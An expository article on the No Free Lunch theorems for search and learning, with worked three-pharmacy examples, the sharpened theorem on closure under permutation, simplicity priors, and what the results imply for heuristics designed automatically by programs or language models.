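# What the No Free Lunch theorems imply for automatically designed heuristics

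## What the No Free Lunch theorems say

The No Free Lunch theorems are a family of mathematical results about search, optimisation and machine learning. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best known of them, that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible problem. The name refers to the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch, because an algorithm's good results on some problems are offset by poor results on the others. Wolpert had already proved similar theorems for machine learning. Wolpert (2020) reports in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the paper on search had more than 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020. Researchers still disagree about its implications.

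Someone who needs a medicine that is in short supply might call the pharmacies in town one by one until one has it. One afternoon's search, with its particular medicine and pattern of stock, is an *instance*, or one concrete problem to solve. The caller may follow a *heuristic*, a rule that usually gives a good solution quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. For example, the caller might try the hospital pharmacy first and, if it has none, a shop that buys from a different wholesaler. All such afternoons in this town, together with how often each pattern of stock occurs, make up a *problem class*, which is a set of instances, or a probability distribution over them, that share some structure. A *black-box search* uses no information about the problem except the values of the points already tried. The caller's search is black-box if the only information about stock comes from earlier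 calls, but not if the caller also has the wholesaler's delivery list.

Evolutionary programs and language models now produce heuristics too. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that we can judge whether a program designs better heuristics than a person only if we specify which problems the heuristics will be used on.

### The theorem

Let X be a finite set of points that a search can try (the pharmacies) and Y a finite set of values that a point can have (in stock, out of stock). A function f from X to Y assigns a value to every point and is one possible instance. If X has n points and Y has k values, there are kⁿ functions. Wolpert and Macready define an algorithm as a rule that takes the points tried so far, with their values, and returns an untried point. A heuristic for choosing which pharmacy to ring next is an algorithm in this sense, as are far more elaborate methods such as simulated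 annealing and evolutionary algorithms.

After m evaluations the algorithm has produced an ordered sequence of m values, which Wolpert and Macready write as $d_m^y$. Their Theorem 1 states that for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and for any such sequence,

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over all functions from X to Y. The term inside the sum is the probability of getting exactly this sequence of values after m evaluations of f with the algorithm in question. For an algorithm without any randomness the term is either 0 or 1, and the sum simply counts the functions that yield the sequence.

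The theorem is about sequences of values, and the familiar statement about performance follows from it. If each sequence occurs as often under one algorithm as under another, so does each score that depends only on the values found, such as the best value so far or the number of evaluations until an acceptable value turns up. Igel points out in *No Free Lunch Theorems* that every statistic of the scores is then the same, including the average and the variance.

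It follows that, averaged over all functions, an algorithm that always moves uphill is no better at finding a maximum than one that always moves downhill, and neither beats picking untried points at random. If one algorithm beats another on some set of functions, the other must win by the same total amount on the rest. Wolpert and Macready also proved a similar theorem, with subtler conditions, for functions that change during the search.

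### A proof by counting

Wolpert and Macready proved Theorem 1 by induction on m, with a fair amount of bookkeeping. For a deterministic algorithm, the same idea gives a short counting proof.

Fix an algorithm and a sequence of values y₁, y₂, …, yₘ. How many of the kⁿ functions give this sequence?

1. The algorithm has to name its first point, x₁, before any value is available, so x₁ is the same for every function. The sequence starts correctly only if f(x₁) = y₁. That settles the value at one point and leaves n − 1 points free, so kⁿ⁻¹ functions remain.
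2. On all of these remaining functions the history so far is identical: the point x₁ with the value y₁. The rule therefore returns the same second point, x₂, on all of them. Because the algorithm never revisits a point, x₂ differs from x₁, and its value is still free. The requirement f(x₂) = y₂ keeps exactly one function in k, which leaves kⁿ⁻².
3. Each later step goes the same way. The history is again identical on all surviving functions, the next point is again new, and the next value again cuts the number by a factor of k.

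After m steps, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still match the observed values. The algorithm's rule affects which functions remain but does not affect how many, and this independence is the theorem. If all kⁿ functions are equally likely, the probability of the sequence is kⁿ⁻ᵐ/kⁿ = 1/kᵐ for any algorithm and any sequence.

The theorems also hold for randomized algorithms. Such an algorithm can make all its random choices before the search begins and then behave like a deterministic one. Its results are therefore a weighted average of the results of deterministic algorithms, which are all equal under the theorems.

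Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* explains the result by imagining an opponent inside the black box who has no function prepared. Each time the search tries a new point, the opponent draws a random value and writes it down. Over a whole run, this produces every function with equal probability, and the order of the points cannot affect the draws. English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, compares the points to identical roulette wheels. A gambler may choose the next wheel by any system, even one that uses earlier results, and the distribution of the numbers stays the same.

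### Eight functions

The smallest useful example has three points, a, b and c, and two possible values, 0 and 1, so there are 2³ = 8 functions. The points could be three pharmacies, with 1 meaning "in stock".

One caller uses a fixed order: a, then b, then c. Another lets the second call depend on the first answer: after a 0 at a the next call goes to c, and after a 1 it goes to b. (Someone who has found the medicine would of course stop. The second call stays in the table so that the sequences have equal length.)

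| Values at a, b, c | Fixed order: first two values | Finds a 1? | Branching order: first two values | Finds a 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | no | 0, 0 | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no | 0, 1 | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | 0, 0 | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | yes | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | yes | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
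| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |

Both orders find a 1 within two evaluations on six of the eight functions. Each pair of values also appears 2³⁻² = 2 times under each order, as the counting proof requires. The two orders have different outcomes on only two rows. The branching order succeeds when only c has stock, and the fixed order succeeds when only b does.

Using the first answer to choose where to look next gains nothing here. Of the four functions in the table with a 0 at a, two have a 1 at b and two have a 1 at c, so an empty shelf at a is no evidence about b or c. In a real town it would be evidence, because shops share suppliers. But in the set of all functions, any two shops' shelves match as often as they differ.

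Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, ran the next larger case by computer. With four points there are 16 functions with values 0 and 1, and 24 fixed orders in which to visit the points. On the full set of 16 functions, the results agreed with the theorem. On new test sets that he built by adding and subtracting these functions, some orders consistently performed better than others. The experiment covers a narrower range of algorithms than the proof, because none of the 24 orders reacts to the values found. The proof does not need experimental support, but the experiment is useful because it shows that a small change in the collection of test functions is enough to produce a ranking.

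Equal performance can also be poor performance. If exactly g of the n points are good, Igel gives the average number of evaluations needed to find the first good one as (n + 1)/(g + 1). This average is over all functions with g good points, a smaller collection on which the algorithms still perform equally. With three pharmacies, only one of which has stock, the average is two calls. With a million candidates and one good one, it is about half a million evaluations for every algorithm.

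### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem weighs all functions equally. Wolpert (2012), in *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean*, insists that this uniform average is a tool for comparing algorithms, not a claim about the world or a recommendation to weigh functions equally. Theorem 1 as stated does not cover situations in which some functions turn up more often than others, and these include practically every situation in which people use a heuristic. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on automated algorithm design, concludes that an advantage becomes possible only once someone restricts the problem class, because the restriction brings in structure that some algorithms can exploit. However, algorithms still tie on average over certain smaller or unevenly weighted collections of functions.

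People can overstate what the theorems imply when they forget that the average weights all problems equally. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1997 paper, write that showing an algorithm to be better on a set of tests proves it worse on average over all problems outside the set. This is mathematically correct but much weaker than it sounds. For example, there are 1,048,576 functions that assign one of two values to each of 20 points. If a new algorithm saves five evaluations on each of ten benchmark functions, it must lose those 50 evaluations across the other 1,048,566, an average of about 0.00005 evaluations per function. Nearly all of these functions are patternless lists of values that nobody will ever want to search. Users should worry about a loss on the next problem of the kind they have, but the theorem gives no information about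 whether one will occur.

Both sets must be finite. This requirement matters little in practice, because digital computers store numbers in 32 or 64 bits, so the sets are always finite there. But it excludes the theory of optimisation over continuous ranges, where *From Performance to Understanding* gives a clear example of algorithms that differ on average. Igel is more cautious and notes that theorists hold differing views.

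Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, because repeated ones would distort the comparison between algorithms. Many working algorithms do return to points they have already tried. In an evolutionary algorithm, for example, a random change can undo the one before it. An algorithm that repeats evaluations is less efficient than one that avoids them, and the theorem does not contradict this. Keeping a table of visited points prevents the repetition but uses some memory.

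The theorems also don't count computing time. They apply equally to an algorithm that works through the points in alphabetical order and one that runs a long simulation before each choice. Igel defends this for the many applications in which evaluating a candidate takes far longer than choosing it, but he names CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method, as an exception. Part of its bookkeeping grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and this can dominate the running time when there are very many dimensions and evaluations are quick. Leaving out computing time is a serious omission for heuristics, because people use them for their speed, and two rules that need the same number of evaluations can take very different amounts of time.

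The last assumption is black-box access, meaning that an algorithm learns about a function only by querying it. Culberson illustrates this with a film scene in which a blind man on a park bench twists a Rubik's cube, holds it up to his friend, asks whether this is it, hears that it is not, and twists again. Theorists still use much the same model. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), which is about language models that design evolutionary algorithms and prove bounds on their running time, an adversary picks a function from a given class, and running time is the number of queries until the algorithm first hits an optimum. The assumption excludes methods that look inside the problem. Wolpert and Macready themselves exclude branch and bound, an exact method that discards whole groups of solutions once the partial solution they share already has too high an objective value.

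*A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) presents a method in which a language model proposes the structure of a solution and a conventional solver tunes its parameters. The paper gives several reasons why this falls outside strict black-box search, including that the model receives rich feedback instead of bare values, that it brings a prior from its training data, and that some evaluations take more resources than others. The rich feedback and unequal resource use do break the theorem's assumptions, but the prior alone would not, because the counting proof applies to any rule for choosing the next point, however it was produced. A prior can still make the rule fit some problems better than others. Consistent with this, the paper predicts an advantage when certain conditions hold, including that good solutions resemble the training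 data, and a tie when they don't.

### Matching an algorithm to its problems

If the functions are not equally likely, one needs to know how likely each is. Write P(f) for the probability that f is the function at hand. This is simply a problem class in the form of a distribution. The probability that algorithm a produces a given sequence is then

$$P(d_m^y \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a)\,P(f).$$

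The right-hand side is an inner product, which multiplies two equally long lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One list describes only how the algorithm behaves on each function, and the other, P(f), describes only the world. The sum is large when the large entries of both lists fall in the same places, which Wolpert and Macready call alignment. In their example, years of research on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) have produced algorithms that align with the kinds of round trip that researchers in the field care about.

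In the three-pharmacy example, each caller's result for a function is 1 if the caller finds the medicine within two calls and 0 otherwise. Across the eight functions, in the order of the table, the fixed order gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the branching order gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Both lists contain six ones, so under the uniform distribution each caller succeeds with probability 6/8 = 0.75.

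Now suppose a and b buy from the same wholesaler, so they tend to run out together, and the eight probabilities, in the same order, are 0.15, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20. The fixed order fails on the first two functions, so it succeeds with probability 0.55. The branching order fails on the first and third, so it succeeds with probability 0.80. If a and c share the wholesaler instead, the two success probabilities swap.

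Each algorithm can be represented as a vector in a space with one axis per function. Under the theorem, the vectors for a given outcome all have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, which represents the uniform distribution, so they lie on a cone around it. Algorithms can differ only in the direction their vectors point away from the diagonal, and that direction helps only if the distribution of problems lies off the diagonal in the same direction.

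Structure in the world does not by itself give one caller an advantage. Suppose the shortage is severe, so that all three shelves are empty with probability 0.65 and each of the other seven patterns has probability 0.05. This distribution is far from uniform, yet each caller succeeds with probability 0.30. Wolpert and Macready make the general point with another theorem, which shows that algorithms also tie when performance is averaged over all distributions P(f) instead of over all functions. They warn practitioners that knowledge not built into the algorithm gives no assurance that it will perform well. A caller who knows that a and b share a wholesaler gains nothing from knowing it if the calls still go out in alphabetical order.

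### Which algorithm, and whose

None of this settles which algorithm is better on a particular class. In principle one can calculate it. Igel treats the search as a sequence of decisions, in which each state is the list of points and values so far and each action is the choice of a next point, and then works backwards from the last evaluation to find the best choice in every state. With the shared wholesaler at a and b, and a 0 at a, the chance of finding stock at b is 0.10/0.55, or about 18%, and at c it is 0.35/0.55, or about 64%. So the next call should go to c, and no way of spending two calls does better than 0.80 in that town. With three pharmacies this takes a minute. For problems of realistic size the number of states grows so fast that the calculation is usually hopeless, and it also requires P(f), which hardly anyone has. Wolpert and Macready concede that even a plausible guess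 at P(f) is often difficult to come by. This leaves a great deal of room for guesswork, tinkering and trial, by people or by programs. (Worst-case comparisons between algorithms are a separate matter, which the theorem does not decide.)

The formula has no term for the designer, so a rule has the same inner product with the distribution of problems whether it was found by an experienced pharmacist or by a program trying rules at random. The theorem therefore rules out a designer, human or machine, whose heuristics are better on average over all possible problems. It gives no reason to believe that a program's heuristics cannot beat a person's on the problems someone actually has.

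In 1996, English attributed good performance to prior information residing in the algorithm, but in later corrections to the same paper he calls this a mistake. The algorithm has a bias towards certain choices, while the information belongs to the practitioner, who observed something about the problem and shaped the algorithm accordingly. The algorithm's bias does not itself justify relying on it. The justification for relying on a rule must come from what its designer knew about the problem class or from how the rule performs in tests on that class.

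Using test results to predict which algorithm designer will do better on new problems also requires an assumption. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each supply a search algorithm for any problem they are given. Smith's algorithms have won most of the comparisons so far. Predicting that they will keep winning relies on a learning rule, and learning has its own No Free Lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible worlds, a rule that predicts the record will reverse does just as well, even if Jones always submits random search. The same argument applies if a language model replaces Smith.

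No one relies on the flip in practice, and Wolpert does not suggest that they should. He remarks that scientists dispute almost every assumption in statistics except the one behind testing on fresh data, and that this assumption is very hard to write down as a distribution over problems. A contest between human and machine designers on problems that neither has seen depends on it. Applying the result to next year's problems also requires assuming that they will come from the same class.

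## Which sets of problems the theorems cover

The original theorem averages over every function from X to Y, which is far more functions than anyone will ever search. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved the sharpened No Free Lunch theorem, which uses a single property to determine the smaller collections of functions on which all algorithms still tie on average.

### Closure under permutation

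Moving the only full shelf from pharmacy c to pharmacy b reassigns the same stock values among the three shops. A set of functions F is *closed under permutation* if it contains every such reassignment of every member, that is, if f∘π belongs to F for each f in F and each permutation π of the points. In Igel's statement of the sharpened theorem, any two algorithms have equal results over F, for every number of steps and every way of scoring the values found, if and only if F is closed under permutation.

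Culberson's opponent inside the black box helps to explain why closure is enough. If the set contains every reassignment of a single function's values to its points, the opponent holds a shuffled stack of cards, one for each point's value, and deals one for each new point tested instead of drawing a fresh random value. (A larger closed set needs several stacks, and the opponent picks one at random before the search begins.) The searcher may know exactly which cards remain, but as *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) points out, every arrangement of the remaining values over the untested points is still equally likely, so no untested point is a better choice than another.

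The functions 100, 010 and 001 (the values at a, b and c) form a closed set, because moving the single 1 always gives another of the three. Whatever rule a caller follows, they find the medicine on the first call for one of these functions, on the second for another and on the third for the remaining one.

Now suppose a van delivers to c first, then b, then a, and sometimes runs out on the way. If a has stock, so does b, and if b has stock, so does c. Only the patterns 000, 001, 011 and 111 are possible. These are the non-decreasing functions. The set is not closed, because reassigning the values of 001 gives 010 and 100, which the delivery route rules out.

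| First call | Finds a 1 among 000, 001, 011, 111 | Finds a 1 among 010, 100, 101, 110 | Total of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A caller who starts at c finds the medicine at once in three of the four cases, while a caller who starts at a does so in only one. Starting at c has no drawback, since c has stock whenever any shop does. Including the four excluded patterns would make the two starting points tie again, but those patterns never occur in this town.

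### Unequal probabilities

The sharpened theorem still treats all functions in the set as equally likely. Igel and Toussaint removed this restriction in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They group functions into blocks, where two functions share a block if they take each value the same number of times. All algorithms perform equally if and only if the functions within each block are equally likely. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, reports that English and Streeter independently proved the same result. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) calls a distribution with equal probability within blocks block-uniform.

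This is why neither caller had an advantage in the severe shortage described earlier. All the patterns with any stock were equally likely, so the probabilities were equal within each block, and any other pair of callers would have tied too. When a and b shared a wholesaler, the probabilities within a block differed, since 001 had probability 0.30 while 010 and 100 had 0.05 each.

The same example illustrates Igel and Toussaint's proof that block-uniformity is necessary. Suppose one caller rings a, b, c in that order and another rings a, c, b, both regardless of the answers. A caller scores a point only if the answers arrive in the sequence 0, 0, 1. The first caller scores when the pattern is 001, which has probability 0.30, and the second when it is 010, which has probability 0.05. The score is artificial, but No Free Lunch requires a tie on every score, so one exception is enough to show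 that it doesn't hold here.

For the same reason, algorithms can tie on a particular score even when the set is not closed. Suppose the set contains only the patterns 001 and 010, and the score is whether the caller finds the medicine within two calls. The fixed order from the earlier table succeeds on 010 and the branching order on 001, so they tie, even though the set is not closed because it lacks 100. Whitley and Rowe's "focused" theorems describe such ties for chosen algorithms and scores. McDermott finds that these theorems add little in practice. They guarantee that random search wins on some problems, but the sharpened theorem already implied this, and no one has shown that those problems matter.

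### Why counting sets does not settle the matter

A closed set must include each block whole or leave it out. With three points and two values there are four blocks, according to whether the function has zero, one, two or three 1s. That gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets, leaving out the empty one, among 2⁸ − 1 = 255 sets in total. In general, the number of blocks is the number of ways to divide |X| points among |Y| values, and so the fraction of sets that are closed is

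$$\frac{2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}}-1}{2^{(|Y|^{|X|})}-1}.$$

With eight points and two values there are nine blocks, so only 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets of functions are closed. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the theorem almost certainly does not apply to a randomly chosen subset of functions. They add that this makes a "free appetizer" possible but does not guarantee a free lunch. The result is stronger for probability distributions, because one picked at random is block-uniform with probability zero.

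However, nobody gets a problem class by picking sets at random. McDermott repeats an objection by Whitley and Watson that every particular set is very improbable under this lottery, including any set of real applications. The delivery van's four patterns are one set in 255, so by the same reasoning they are less likely to be drawn than a closed set is. Problem classes come from some process in the world, and whether the theorems cover a class depends on whether that process treats all the points alike. Rolling dice to choose the code for a combination lock does treat them alike. Exactly one code opens the lock, each is equally likely, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the others. McDermott knows of no closed set that arises as a real-world problem, but the lock is one, and it confirms the theorem because no order of trying the codes is better than any other.

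Igel and Toussaint saw the weakness of the counting argument and offered a better one. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, their earlier paper, had already argued that practical problem classes are unlikely to be closed. In most applications some points are neighbours, such as two delivery routes that differ by one swap, and the functions of interest respect this neighbourhood structure in some way. Suppose the three pharmacies stand in a row, each has no packs (0), a few (1) or plenty (2), and stock never jumps from 0 to 2 between neighbours. The pattern 0, 1, 2 is allowed, but rearranging it to 0, 2, 1 puts a pharmacy with no packs next to one with plenty, so the set is not closed. Any limit of this kind on steepness also prevents a set from being closed, as does a limit that keeps the number of local minima below the largest possible.

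McDermott also gives examples. In MAX-2-SAT, each problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or x₁", and an assignment's score is the number of clauses it satisfies. With three variables and this one clause, two of the eight assignments score 0 and the other six score 1. If one of the zeros is moved so that they fall on 000 and 011, no list of clauses gives the resulting scores. A score of 0 at 000 means that no clause contains a negated variable. The assignment 111 then satisfies every clause, so its score of 1 means that there is only one clause. Three such clauses are possible, and each scores 0 only at 000 and at one assignment with a single 1, so none of them scores 0 at 011.

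His second example is a travelling salesman problem with six cities, whose best tour has length 6 and whose worst has length 32. If these two values are exchanged and all the others kept, the tour 1-2-3-4-5-6 has length 32, but swapping any two adjacent cities gives a tour of length 8. Together, the six tours produced by these swaps use each road of the tour 1-2-3-4-5-6 four times and each of six other roads twice, so those other roads would need a total length of (6 × 8 − 4 × 32)/2 = −40. McDermott writes that the equations have no solution, which is true only if distances cannot be negative, as they cannot be on any real map.

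### An estimate for real-world problems

Proofs like these each cover one class of problems. *Arbitrary function optimisation with metaheuristics* (García-Martínez, Rodriguez and Lozano, 2012) estimates a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ that the theorem holds for all real-world problems whose solutions are strings of bits.

They gathered ten such problem classes from the literature and compared random search with four standard methods: repeated local search, simulated annealing, tabu search and an evolutionary algorithm called CHC. After a million evaluations on each of 1,000 randomly drawn instances, tabu search had the best average rank of the five methods (2.05) and random search had the worst (4.77).

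In a second experiment, García-Martínez and colleagues scrambled the problems by attaching the values to randomly chosen solutions, which approximates closure. Versions of the algorithms that never repeat an evaluation tied. Among the ordinary versions, simulated annealing and CHC fell behind random search. The researchers suspect that these two repeat evaluations more often, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) had shown that repetition breaks the conditions for a tie. Scrambling left each problem's list of values essentially unchanged and altered only which solution had which value, so the four methods' advantage must have come from the original arrangement.

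García-Martínez and colleagues reason that for the theorem to hold on real problems, there must be other real problem classes on which the rankings reverse and random search ends up among the best. None of the ten classes showed this reversal. They then used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next case has some property as (s + 1)/(N + 2), where s of the N cases so far have had it. With s = 0 and N = 10, the chance that the next class is reversed is 1/12. Balancing the ten known classes would take ten reversed ones, so they raised 1/12 to the tenth power.

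This last step misapplies Laplace's rule, which treats the underlying rate as unknown and revises its estimate after each case. If each successive class were reversed, the estimate would rise from 1/12 to 2/13, then to 3/14, and so on up to 10/21. The product of these ten fractions is 1/352,716, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 175,000 times the published figure.

The method fails even with correct arithmetic, because closure does not require ten reversed classes. The losses in a closed set can be spread thinly over an enormous number of patternless functions, without any reversed class. If real problems did form a closed set, almost all of them would be patternless, so finding ten structured classes in a row would be far stronger evidence against closure than Laplace's rule implies. That inference holds only if the literature is a fair sample of real problems. García-Martínez and colleagues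 admit that they cannot prove this and say that research would be futile if it were false. But researchers have good reason to publish problems on which their methods work, and some of the ten classes are artificial test functions, such as counting the ones in a string.

Their qualitative conclusion still holds without an estimate. A single missing reassignment breaks closure, as the MAX-2-SAT example shows, and satisfiability was among their ten classes.

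### Almost no free lunch

Even when two algorithms have different average performance, the difference may be very small, and the algorithm that does better on one function may do much worse on a similar one. Droste, Jansen and Wegener made this precise in their "almost no free lunch" theorem, which Igel states in full. Take any algorithm and any function f that assigns one of N values to each string of n bits. There are at least $N^{2^{n/3}-1}$ functions that differ from f on at most $2^{n/3}$ strings and for which the algorithm has a probability of at most $2^{-n/3}$ of finding the optimum within $2^{n/3}$ steps.

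With n = 30 there are about 1.07 billion strings, and $2^{n/3}$ is 1,024. The idea behind the theorem is that 1,024 steps cover very little ground:

1. Divide the strings into 1,048,576 groups of 1,024 each. A run on f enters at most 1,024 groups, so there is some group that it enters with probability at most 1/1,024.
2. At one string in that group, put a value higher than any other. The remaining 1,023 strings in the group can have any values, which gives N¹⁰²³ different functions.
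3. Until the algorithm enters the group, it has no way to distinguish the new function from f. It therefore misses the new optimum with probability at least 1,023/1,024.

Considering only simple functions does not remove the difficulty. Exponentially many of these altered functions need a program only slightly longer than the one for f, with the extra length at most proportional to n. McDermott constructs an even simpler deceptive function by taking one on which searching near the best points works well and swapping the values of its best and worst points. The new function takes hardly any longer to describe, and averaged over the two functions, a search that follows the best points does no better than one that follows the worst.

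How worrying this is depends on what the user wants. Under the theorem, a run fails if it misses the optimum, however good its result. On an altered function, the algorithm will, with probability at least 1,023/1,024, find what it would have found on f in the same number of steps, so someone who needs a good packing or a short route may never notice the hidden optimum. The theorem also gives no reason to expect altered functions in practice. They are built around the blind spots of one particular algorithm, so they are unlikely to turn up unless an adversary chooses the problems.

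The theorem is more damaging to conclusions from benchmarks. A test function can resemble an application's functions at nearly every point and be about as complex, yet still be a poor guide to where their optima lie. Igel names two ways to generalize results from test functions to a whole class without testing every instance. One is a formal proof, which can be extremely difficult. The other is invariance. For example, an algorithm that uses only the ranking of function values behaves identically on f and on its logarithm, so a result on one also holds for the other.

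### Can researchers ignore the theorems?

McDermott argues that researchers can usually ignore the theorems if they work on metaheuristics, which are general-purpose search methods such as simulated annealing. The theorems concern a fixed set of points, so good results on problems of one size imply neither good nor bad results on problems of another size. An algorithm that does well on vehicle routing also need not do badly on scheduling, because its poor results can all be on functions that no one wants to solve. An algorithm could therefore beat random search on every problem of interest without contradicting the theorems, although McDermott thinks it unlikely that one algorithm wins on all of those problems.

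He also collects cases in which researchers used the theorem to explain their data. In one, the best algorithm varied across 42 traffic simulation experiments, and the researchers concluded that this proved the theorems valid in their field. Those 42 experiments are far from a closed set. The theorem does not explain the common finding that rankings change from problem to problem.

Wolpert and Macready warn that knowledge has to be built into the algorithm. McDermott replies that an algorithm's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows. He says standard methods became specialised to the problems people care about through decades of trial and error, in which researchers kept what worked, often without being able to name the property it exploited. These positions are compatible, because McDermott is explaining how an algorithm can succeed, while Wolpert and Macready are asking what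 justifies expecting success beforehand. A program that evolves heuristics by trial and error could likewise produce a good one that nobody can explain.

McDermott uses the anthropic principle to justify assuming that problems have structure. The principle is that we can only find ourselves in a universe that allows observers to exist. Organisms survive by acting on implicit predictions, and evolution works only if a small change in DNA tends to have a less drastic effect than a random rewrite, so a universe without exploitable structure would contain no observers. This is a reasonable argument that some structure exists, but it is very coarse. It supports the belief that similar solutions often have similar values, but it doesn't help us choose between two packing rules for next month's orders. McDermott concedes that a claim that performance will generalise still requires support.

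### Simplicity as an assumption

Some theorists want an assumption that is weaker than knowledge of a particular class of problems but strong enough that the theorems no longer apply. They usually propose Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. They developed this assumption mainly for supervised learning, in which a program sees some inputs with their correct labels and predicts the labels of the rest.

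Lattimore and Hutter give a short version of the No Free Lunch theorem for learning in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). If all labellings are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of (|Y| − 1)/|Y| on unseen inputs, where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels that is one half, the same as guessing. The proof uses only the fact that every label for a new input is still equally likely once the other labels are known.

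A bias towards simplicity gives no advantage when performance is averaged over all target functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) illustrates this with functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. Averaged over all these functions, any learner is wrong on half the inputs it has not seen. But on the simpler ones, both a neural network and a learner restricted to simple hypotheses did better than chance.

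Lattimore and Hutter argue that simple functions deserve more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function. Under the *universal distribution*, a function whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves the weight. Feeding random coin flips to a computer as its program gives nearly the same distribution. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this approach and calls the assumption that there is no structure to exploit absurd for any real-world situation.

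Everitt and colleagues proved that this prior gives a free lunch in search, even when the score is simply the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum. But under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm can do much better than random search.

A simplicity prior that justifies learning may justify very little optimism about search, unless the user has a further reason to rule out isolated optima. Functions like the combination lock, which are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, are very simple, because a program can specify one by naming the point, which takes about 20 bits for a million points. Each such function gets a weight of roughly one in a million, up to a constant factor, but there are a million of them, so together they keep a substantial share of the total. Every search needs about half a million evaluations on average on these functions, which far exceeds any savings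 on other functions. Learning them is much easier, since predicting 0 everywhere is wrong at only one point.

Simplicity is also a problematic criterion, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) discuss in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a suitable language can make any preference look like a preference for simplicity. In their example, a function with 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious candidate, f(x) = x, returns 0 for 0, while the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits the data equally well and returns 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are evenly divided among the 19 possible outputs for 0.

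Pointing to the past success of straight lines runs into the same difficulty as pointing to Professor Smith's record of wins. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the difficulty remains even if each past problem revealed its whole function, and they apply this to evolution. In an imagined population of unlimited size, each creature is born with a fixed function and survives a day only if it answers that day's input correctly. After three days, all the survivors are right about the first three inputs. But if the initial population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of them survive the fourth day. McDermott's anthropic argument has the same limit, because the existence of survivors shows only that past answers were right.

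Ebtekar and colleagues propose to replace simplicity with accessibility. Their ideal predictor favours programs that are short for someone who already has a given body of information, which they call a vantage point. They prove that another predictor can outperform it only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. This limits how far the ideal predictor can fall behind others, but does not guarantee that any of them predicts well. The ideal predictor is also incomputable, and they describe the evidence they cite that leading AI systems approximate it as preliminary.

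## When a program searches for the heuristic

A caller who knows which pharmacies share a wholesaler still has to use that knowledge to choose an order of calls. Finding a good order is itself a search, over heuristics instead of pharmacies, and each heuristic's value is its average score on a class of problems. A *hyper-heuristic* is a program that carries out this search instead of looking for solutions directly. Burke, Hyde and colleagues describe two kinds in *Exploring Hyper-heuristic Methodologies with Genetic Programming*: some select heuristics that people wrote, and others generate new ones from parts. A person who invents a heuristic, tests it and keeps it if it beats the last one is searching the same space.

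### Twelve rules for two calls

With three pharmacies and two calls, this space is small enough to list. A rule has three choices for the first call, two for the second call if the first shelf is empty, and two if it is not. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 rules. The score is again whether the caller finds the medicine within two calls.

If all eight stock patterns are equally likely, each of the 12 rules has an average score of 0.75, so the designer's search landscape is flat. The same is true of any problem class that is closed under permutation and whose functions are all equally likely, which is Igel and Toussaint's condition. Rules chosen by an experienced pharmacist, an evolutionary program or a roll of the dice are then equally good. If a designer tests the rules on a few afternoons, one will probably come out ahead by luck, but its lead doesn't predict how it will do on the next afternoon.

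When a and b share a wholesaler, the landscape has two levels. The four rules that ring a and b score 0.55, and the other eight score 0.80. A rule picked at random scores about 0.72 on average, so a designer can do better by testing rules before choosing one. The designer doesn't need to know that wholesalers exist, because the test scores already reflect their effect.

None of the 12 rules repeats a call. A rule that calls *a* twice scores only 0.50, so a designer can improve it even on a closed class, without knowing anything about the problems.

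### A free lunch for designers

Poli and Graff (2009), in *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists*, prove that in some practical situations one way of searching for heuristics can be better than another. Each set of test problems defines a function that assigns every heuristic its score on those problems. By the sharpened theorem, all ways of searching for heuristics perform equally well if the set of these functions is closed under permutation. Poli and Graff argue that it usually cannot be closed. According to McDermott, their reason is that a designer can test each heuristic on only a few problems compared with the number of values that the objective function can take.

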